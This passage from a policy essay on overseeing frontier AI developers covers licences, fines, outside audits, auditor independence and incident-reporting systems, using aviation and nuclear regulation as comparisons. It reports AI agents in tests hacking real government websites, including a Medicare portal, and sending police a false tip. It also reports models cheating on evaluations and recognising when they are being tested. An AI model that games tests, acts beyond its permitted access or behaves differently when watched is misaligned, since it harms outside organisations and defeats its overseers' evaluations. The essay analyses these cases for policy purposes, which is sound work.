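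A regulator also needs the power to act on what it finds. Bullock describes xAI's safety framework as bare and general compared with its rivals', but sees no realistic way to make the company improve it under SB 53, which sets few requirements for quality. The Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard. That standard shouldn't depend entirely on comparing developers with each other, because if all of them were equally careless, none would look worse than average.

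### Threatening to revoke a licence

Revoking a licence can be a regulator's strongest penalty, but developers will fear it only if they believe the regulator might do it. The threat is weak when customers have no other developer to switch to.

Suppose that all *n* developers are the same size and each has the spare capacity to serve 20 percent more customers. If one loses its licence, the others can take on 0.2 × (*n* − 1) of its customers. That is 20 percent in a market of two and 40 percent in a market of three. The others can take on all of its customers only if the market had at least six developers to begin with.

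If an AI developer closed, its rivals could replace its services more easily than in most industries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and cloud companies could rent the same chips to a rival. Customers would still have to adapt their software and check that another model did the work as well, which could take a hospital or bank months.

The Fable order shows that a government may act against a leading developer when other developers remain. But it applied only to Anthropic's most capable models, so customers could use a rival's model or an older one from Anthropic. Closing the whole company would have been much more disruptive.

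### Boeing and its regulator

Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets. Boeing needs the FAA's approval for the design of each type of aircraft, for its production system, and for each finished aircraft.

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of this work on its behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX investigations, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did it, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. This arrangement saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but Boeing pays these employees and can pressure them.

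Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings activated the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA. It also found that some Boeing employees with delegated powers had not passed on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

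These findings fit regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. A shortage of staff and expertise may also have made the FAA rely on Boeing. AI regulators would face the same problem if only a few developers employed most of the people who understood frontier models.

China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Having several regulators partly made up for having few manufacturers, since each regulator could compare its decision with the others'.

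The FAA then kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months but didn't close Boeing's factories. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

Stopping production would have hurt airlines as well as Boeing, because they could not have quickly turned to Airbus instead. At the end of 2023, Airbus had about 8,600 aircraft on order and had delivered 735 that year, so filling those orders would have taken almost 12 years at that rate. The production limit hurt Boeing, which wanted to build more, but airlines kept receiving aircraft. The FAA may also have thought that closing the factories was too severe a response to the accident, so the case doesn't prove that it was afraid to act.

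An AI regulator could similarly bar a careless developer from training a more capable model or accepting new customers until it fixed a problem, while letting existing customers keep their current models. This would be easier to threaten than shutting the developer down, even in a duopoly.

Fines can serve the same purpose if they are large enough. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for the same company.

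### How rules change the number of developers

Rules also affect how many developers there are. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $68 billion in annual revenue spends about 0.03 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 20 percent. If the smaller company made a yearly profit of $15 million before the rules, it would lose $5 million a year under them.

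A licence also adds the cost of waiting for approval. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and can't sell its model during a six-month review needs another $60 million to survive, while an established developer can keep selling its older models. Critics therefore argue that licensing protects incumbents, and they can point out that OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023.

The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. The company with $100 million in revenue would fall below SB 53's $500 million limit, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. For a company at that limit, the same $20 million would be 4 percent of revenue. The Great American AI Act would exempt developers with revenue below $50 million even from basic reporting. One of its sponsors says that start-ups, open-source developers and organisations with fewer resources would not have to file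 transparency reports (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

A computing threshold also excludes most small firms in practice. At the chip speed used above, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the training run costs about $140 million, seven times as much as a year's compliance.

This reply is convincing for existing duties, but it has limits. Suppose crossing the $500 million limit would cost a developer just below it the full $20 million. At a profit margin of 15 percent, the developer would need another $133 million in revenue to earn that back, so it might delay growth or sell itself to a larger rival. Duties that increase gradually would avoid this jump. A licence required of every developer would not exempt smaller ones, and as training gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold would require more small firms to get one.

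State legislation suggests that large companies have influenced regulation mainly by making it lighter. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law. California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluations from their bills amid industry opposition, although Illinois kept them. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have advised on nearly every framework. The lighter rules could reflect regulatory capture, but legislators may also have wanted to avoid burdening a new industry. Light rules also don't keep newcomers out.

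The number of developers also affects how much each gains from lobbying. Suppose a weaker rule would save the industry $60 million and a campaign for it costs $5 million. With three equal firms, each would save $20 million, so any of them would pay for the campaign alone. With fifty, each would save only $1.2 million, so they would have to share the cost, perhaps through a trade association. A larger field may also include firms that want different rules, and their objections can help a regulator notice when a proposal mainly serves the leading firms.

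Exempting small firms protects competition, but it can also exempt the least careful developer. A law could reduce this problem by letting a regulator extend its duties to a small developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That would spare most small firms the $20 million, but the regulator would first have to find the dangerous model among developers that file few reports. Someone other than the developer would also have to run the test, because a developer might avoid a test that could bring it new duties.

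## Testing and outside audits

Developers usually decide what outside testers can see of a model and for how long. An evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by having it try to break into a simulated computer network. An audit also checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, such as protecting its model weights from theft.

### What a tester needs

A tester with the same access as a customer can send requests and read the answers to see how well the finished product resists misuse. But these tests may miss abilities that a thief could use after stealing the model and removing its safeguards. With deeper access, a tester can try a version without safeguards, read the model's reasoning or retrain it to bring out hidden skills. An auditor also needs internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, from a time-limited look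 at one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

The result also depends on how much time and computing power the tester uses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured capability. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of hacking tasks on a budget of $100 each and 60 percent on $1,000 each. An auditor that wanted to please its client could choose the smaller budget and truthfully report the more reassuring 30 percent.

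Models can distort the results too. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and a model that gets the answer without doing the task can look more capable than it is. In another experiment, an AI agent inside AISI's closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during the test than with customers.

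Finally, someone has to be able to act on what the tester finds. Most outside testers can't.

| Outside tester | How it gets access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
| US national security agencies | Voluntary early access | No |
| An auditor under the White House accord | The developer hires it | No, a committee of the company's board oversees the results |
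| The European Commission's AI Office | Legal power to demand access | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The American arrangement dates from June 2026 and gives agencies 30 days to review the models best at hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute hopes its advice will later shape formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements on developers.

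### How much the institutes can test

In posts from April to October 2026, AISI named seven models it had tested, from five developers: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, and one each from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. It may have tested others without announcing it. Most of these tests were about cyberattacks, so fewer models probably went through a full set of tests for every major danger.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. (AISI's October post names a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body under a new name.) Testers don't need a developer's permission to study an open-weight model, so they can examine models from companies that have joined no agreement. But if they only get access when the model is released, their findings come too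 late to prevent the release.

In 2024, AISI said it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. This makes sense for a small staff when three companies lead, but with many developers it leaves out a company that is six months behind and has poor safeguards.

A testing institute's workload rises with the number of developers. If each developer releases four major models a year and every model gets a 30-day review, the institute has about one review under way at a time with three developers, four with twelve, and sixteen with fifty. More reviews require more staff, and testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI's test agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If each testing organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious accident or theft, the chance of at least one is 3 percent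 with three organisations and 26 percent with thirty. Several auditors could lower this risk by sharing one well-guarded facility.

Private testers include the non-profit METR, the security company Irregular, which has worked with AISI, and firms that already audit companies' cybersecurity, such as Schellman. In *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), wrote that technical evaluators understand models while professional auditors understand company controls and evidence, and that neither skill alone qualifies someone to judge everything. So fewer firms can do a complete AI audit than the number selling AI audits suggests.

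### When an auditor can afford to report bad news

An auditor with three clients that pay equal fees loses a third of its income if one leaves, while an auditor with fifty loses 2 percent. *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argued that this makes auditors with more clients more trustworthy. They also have more to lose if the public discovers that they covered something up.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the client leaves with probability *p*. If it hides the fault, the truth comes out with probability *q*, and all *n* of its clients leave. Honesty costs the auditor *p* fees on average and hiding the fault costs *nq*, so honesty pays if

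*n* ≥ *p*/*q*.

If *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 10 percent, the auditor needs at least five clients. If *p* rises to 90 percent because many other auditors are available, it needs at least nine.

Competition among auditors therefore makes honesty more expensive for them and splits clients among more firms. The table assumes each auditor has an independent 20 percent chance of being willing to overlook a serious fault.

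| Developers | Auditors | Income an auditor loses with one client | Chance that a developer can find a lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 20% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 89% |

A single auditor looks best on both measures, but if it is lenient or overlooks a danger, that failure affects the whole industry. It might also be unable to audit fifty developers.

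Having many clients doesn't guarantee that an auditor will be honest. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Andersen's Houston office depended heavily on Enron and approved its misleading accounts. A large AI auditor could have the same problem if one of its teams depended on a single developer for its income.

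Outside evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but a company that disliked its findings could still refuse it early access to the next model.

### Evidence from factories, garages and bond ratings

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for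 accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut it most. Some of the same audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers changed several rules together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

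*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined competition between testers using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state restricted the price of a test, so garages had little room to compete on price, but they could attract drivers by being lenient. New garages were especially lenient. This wasn't an experiment, and areas with many garages could differ in other ways, but the customers' behaviour is consistent with drivers going where their cars will pass.

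Even one more competitor among rating agencies may affect their ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business of rating companies' debt, and the companies paid for their own ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that where the market share of a third agency, Fitch, grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this. They found that Fitch had gained most in industries that differed in other ways, and that the link between its share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for those differences.

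The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence of the three, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random. It suggests that AI developers shouldn't choose or pay their own auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors from a qualified list. This would help even with only three developers, since an auditor that reported a fault would lose no income. Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a model would help a terrorist or hide its aims. Two AI auditors might disagree only because they used different tests.

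### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lets the company being audited choose its auditor, as the old rules in Gujarat did. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Gan describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

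The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

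The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish the audit results. Desai points out that it also doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire the firm that designed its controls and limit the audit to a few of them, and it would keep the same promise as a developer that gave a demanding auditor full access. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit industry, warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both writers' firms would gain from rules that favoured established auditors, but their warning is consistent with the evidence from New York's garages.

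There are only six clients, so if three audit firms had two each, losing one contract would halve a firm's income from the accord. A large cybersecurity auditor with thousands of other customers could bear that loss, but a small AI specialist might not.

An auditor could at least compare each company with its own promises, although a company with a vague policy would be easier to approve than one with strict commitments. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include all six that later signed the accord, counting xAI's policy as SpaceX's. None of the six Chinese developers counted earlier is on the list or signed the accord.

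Better audits might lead developers to put more effort into safety, but in Gan's model, developers would then race faster. In the case described earlier, where a safety share of 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, the three developers raise their capability research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is everything left after safety. When models are safer, each month of delay prevents less harm, so developers have less reason to delay.

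The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive without giving it more computing power.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if the pace stays the same | Risk once developers speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Most of the benefit remains in every row, so this is not an argument against audits. According to the accord, turning its steps into law "may make sense" later. That would make the audits compulsory, but each developer could still choose its own speed.

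Gan's model leaves out the most direct use of an audit, finding a fault before it causes harm. It also assumes that developers lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. Real companies need the revenue from those customers, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

### A standards body that the developers run

The joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would fill the gaps in the accord by deciding which auditors are qualified. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that it was working on the body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information then reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it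 by early 2027.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports on the proposed authority, which would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce its decisions. The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, so the current plan has no government oversight.

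The companies modeled the planned AI authority on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can fine or expel one without endangering its budget. The law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. The AI authority, by contrast, would begin with three companies. If they shared its costs equally, a company that disliked a ruling could leave, taking a third of the budget with it, and would still be free to sell its models.

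The authority would also let the audited companies certify their own auditors. An auditor that was too strict with one founding company might fear losing its certificate, and with it all its clients instead of one, which removes the advantage of having many clients. Outside directors, public reasons for each decision and a right of appeal to a government agency would reduce this danger. The plan's common tests would still help by making it harder for an auditor to win business by choosing easy ones. Smaller developers would want a say in those tests, because otherwise the three leaders could write standards that only they can afford to meet.

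### Resident inspectors or random checks

With two or three developers, a regulator can station inspectors at each one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at power plants, where its resident inspectors can walk in on any working day. Inspectors at an AI company could do things that a test shortly before release would not cover, such as watching a training run as it happened, talking to worried engineers and seeing models that the company uses only internally. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators access like an employee's is similar.

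If each developer needs 10 inspectors, 3 developers need 30 and 50 developers need 500. Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to see its problems as normal, or hope for a job there. The nuclear regulator limits how long its inspectors stay at a plant. Rotating inspectors works better with five developers than with one, because an inspector who moves can bring experience from a comparable company.

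With fifty developers, a regulator would have to rely mostly on standard tests that accredited auditors can run. AISI has published parts of its testing system so that other organisations can build their own. Developers can train their models on published questions, so the regulator should keep some questions secret and replace them often. It should also fix the computing budget for each test so that auditors can't compete by offering a smaller one.

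The regulator could then repeat a random sample of the audits. If an auditor saves $500,000 by skipping tests, and the regulator repeats one audit in five, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. If an auditor cheated on five audits, the regulator would have a 67 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. The United States checks financial auditors in a similar way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most of the others at least once every three years.

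| Market | Main check | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | Inspectors at both companies | A public regulator | Inspectors grow close to the companies |
| A handful | Inspectors, plus outside tests of each major model | A regulator, which pays from a common fund | Few qualified auditors to choose from |
| Many | Standard tests, with random repeat checks | A lottery among accredited auditors | Dangers that the standard tests don't cover |

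A market with a few leaders and many followers needs more than one method of oversight. A regulator with 30 inspectors could station them at the three most capable developers and use standard tests for the rest. If a follower did unexpectedly well on a test for dangerous capabilities, inspectors could move there from a developer that had fallen behind.

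## Sharing reports of incidents and threats

Inspectors and auditors examine one developer at a time, but a fault in one developer's model may also be present in other developers' models. Developers can help each other find such faults by sharing reports of what went wrong or nearly went wrong.

### What developers report and who acts on it

A report can describe a failure, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, or a near miss, such as an agent trying to delete it but lacking permission. It can also warn of an attack, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards), or of a dangerous capability a developer finds while testing an unreleased model.

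The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means stopping the harm and repairing the damage. The Forum warns that requiring reports doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond to them.

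A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can try it on its own models, block it, and search its logs for earlier uses. An organisation can close the security hole that an agent used to enter its website. A government can warn others at risk and look for patterns across companies.

### How pooling speeds up detection

Suppose the industry handles 100 million sessions a day, and the same fault appears in every developer's models once in 10 million sessions. The fault then appears ten times a day across the industry. Engineers dismiss the first few cases as random errors and recognise the fault after five cases. The table also shows a rarer fault that appears once in a billion sessions.

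| Who collects the sightings | Time to recognise the common fault | Time to recognise the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| All developers together | Half a day | 50 days |
| One of three equal developers | 1.5 days | 150 days |
| One of fifty equal developers | 25 days | Almost 7 years |

For the common fault, pooling reports saves one day with three developers and more than 24 days with fifty. Pooling also prevents harm, because without it every developer has to see the fault five times for itself, for a total of 15 cases with three developers and 250 with fifty.

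Pooling reports helps less if developers' models have different faults, since it can't speed up the discovery of a fault that only one company's models have. Pools also miss sessions that nobody reports. If half of all sessions ran on open-weight models on private hardware and went unreported, the pool would take twice as long to discover a fault. Members also need common definitions, because nobody will count reports of the same fault together if each company files them under a different name.

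### Problems in large and small groups

If every developer exchanges reports directly with every other, three developers need three links and fifty need 1,225. A central body reduces the 1,225 links to fifty, one for each member. It can also remove duplicate reports and decide who needs each warning.

A larger group makes free-riding easier. A developer that has already fixed a fault gains nothing directly by telling its rivals, and writing the report takes time and may embarrass the developer. It shares mainly to get reports in return. Each member supplies about half the reports that another receives in a group of three, but only about 2 percent in a group of fifty, where the others are less likely to notice if it stops. The central body could exclude members that contribute nothing, but a small developer may have seen few faults, and excluding it would leave its systems with faults that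 other members already know about.

Leaks also become more likely. If each member has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the shared jailbreaks, the chance of at least one leak is 3 percent with three members and 39 percent with fifty. The central body can reduce this risk by sending full details only to members that need them.

Anonymous reporting works poorly when there are few developers. If there are only two, each knows that any report it didn't write came from the other. With three, a developer reading another's report has a 50 percent chance of guessing its source, even without clues in the text. With fifty, the chance is about 2 percent. Small groups therefore have to rely on rules about how rivals may use a report.

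### Existing agreements and laws

In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards or tests. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks, and safety protocols.

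The Forum says this has improved members' safety, but few details of the system are public, as Felstead noted, so it is hard to judge by how much. Members have also been cautious because of antitrust worries, which the proposed exemption is meant to reduce. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members, though the Forum hopes to include more companies.

Laws can require reports from companies that would not volunteer them.

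| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office within the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 gives developers only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The deadline in the EU's voluntary code of practice depends on the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers send a short first report by the deadline and a fuller one later.

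SB 53 covers few near misses, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident it defines require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Perhaps five to eight large developers fall under the law, so readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes.

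The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow definitions of what must be reported, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Narrow definitions would also give its members less to report, but the concern is reasonable because a regulator with enough staff to read 20 reports a day couldn't read 2,000.

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, is broader but not binding. In the text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They want to share timely information on serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and early signs of serious harm. But they promise only to consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and name no deadline or central recipient.

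The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert shared under the call might not reach one of the three leading developers.

### AI agents on government websites

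In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had acted on real government websites without permission. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another agency, then hacked a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

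| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About September 19 | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. It sent the email to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account. Under a two-stage system like the EU code's, it could have sent a warning immediately and the analysis later.

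If the clock had started on August 12, a five-day deadline would have expired on August 17 and California's 15-day deadline on August 27. But California's law, SB 53, probably did not apply, because the breach injured nobody and OpenAI described no deception by the agent. The EU's duties might not have applied either, because the agent was internal and acted on a computer system outside Europe. Even if they had, OpenAI would have had to notify the EU, not the Australian government. No reporting deadline could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach during that time.

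PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the speed and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures were not designed for such incidents. It recommended that Australia consider requiring reports by set deadlines, including reports of misaligned behaviour. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

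In other cases, outsiders noticed first. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to US Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites over the summer, though the agencies said this exposed no private data (Elliott and Huo, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*). According to Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*), researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the activity. Transluce also searched public web traffic records and found two failed hacking attempts by AI agents, one on a US Education Department site and one on Canada's national archives (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 30, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*).

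One company's disclosure can prompt another to search its own records. In July, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found three, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions. One detailed report was more useful than several unexplained sightings would have been, because Anthropic learned from it what to look for.

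Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed a set that also involved internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other cases as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a warning would also have been useful to any other developer using that partner's tests.

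On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on federal, state and local government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that in one case Claude sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

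Voluntary disclosure lets companies decide what to reveal. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a September letter to Anthropic that the company had not released its logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment. Görgen notes that OpenAI left the Australian breach off a list of incidents it published in September. The White House accord does not assign any public authority to receive reports, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would let them help define what counts as a reportable incident.

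### What immunity buys in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood their instructions for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses, but many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts can call the person who filed a report for details before removing anything that identifies them. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

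The FAA will also normally not fine people or suspend their licence if they file a report within ten days of a violation, or of learning about it. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 5 percent chance of discovering the mistake on its own. Without immunity, a pilot who stays silent loses $1,000 on average, while one who reports the mistake loses the full $20,000. With immunity, reporting costs almost nothing and removes the $1,000 expected loss. The FAA gives up some penalties, most of which it would never have imposed, but learns about near misses it would otherwise not hear about.

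A similar rule for AI could protect developers that promptly report unintended incidents that cause no serious harm. With a ten-day limit, OpenAI would have lost its protection for the Medicare breach by August 22. But the aviation system protects individuals, and employees of AI companies may also know about dangers that their managers do not report. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. Signatories of the Paris Call promised confidential channels for such warnings. Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because perhaps only ten people at one company know about a test.

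### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry also learned too late from a near miss. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

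The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year. INPO collects reports of unusual events, warns other plants, and sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers from other utilities. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but presents them to the heads of all the companies at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

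Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) argues that this pressure works because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, however, INPO's repeated criticism of management had little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure worked best after a regulator had shown that it would act.

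INPO had more than fifty member utilities in the 1980s, so this kind of pressure doesn't require a duopoly. But AI developers compete for customers, while most of those utilities served separate regions and did not. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to new restrictions that cost a rival $2 billion, but the rival also picks up $3 billion of the careless developer's business. The rival gains $1 billion and has little financial reason to help prevent the accident. If the government instead stopped all frontier development for six months, at a cost of $10 billion to each company, the rival would lose $7 billion even after counting the new business, and would have good reason to press the careless developer to improve.

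## What telephone and cloud regulation show

American nuclear operators shared warnings because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Telephone companies shared warnings reliably only after a series of failures led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make reporting compulsory. Telephone service is useful for comparing market structures because the FCC has overseen it under a monopoly, an oligopoly and a market with thousands of providers. Cloud computing adds a case in which a few suppliers serve customers in almost every industry.

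### The Bell monopoly

Until 1984, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most American local telephone networks and long-distance lines, and designed and made their own equipment. Bell could therefore set one standard and apply it across its network. Its engineers designed electronic switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, an average of three minutes a year.

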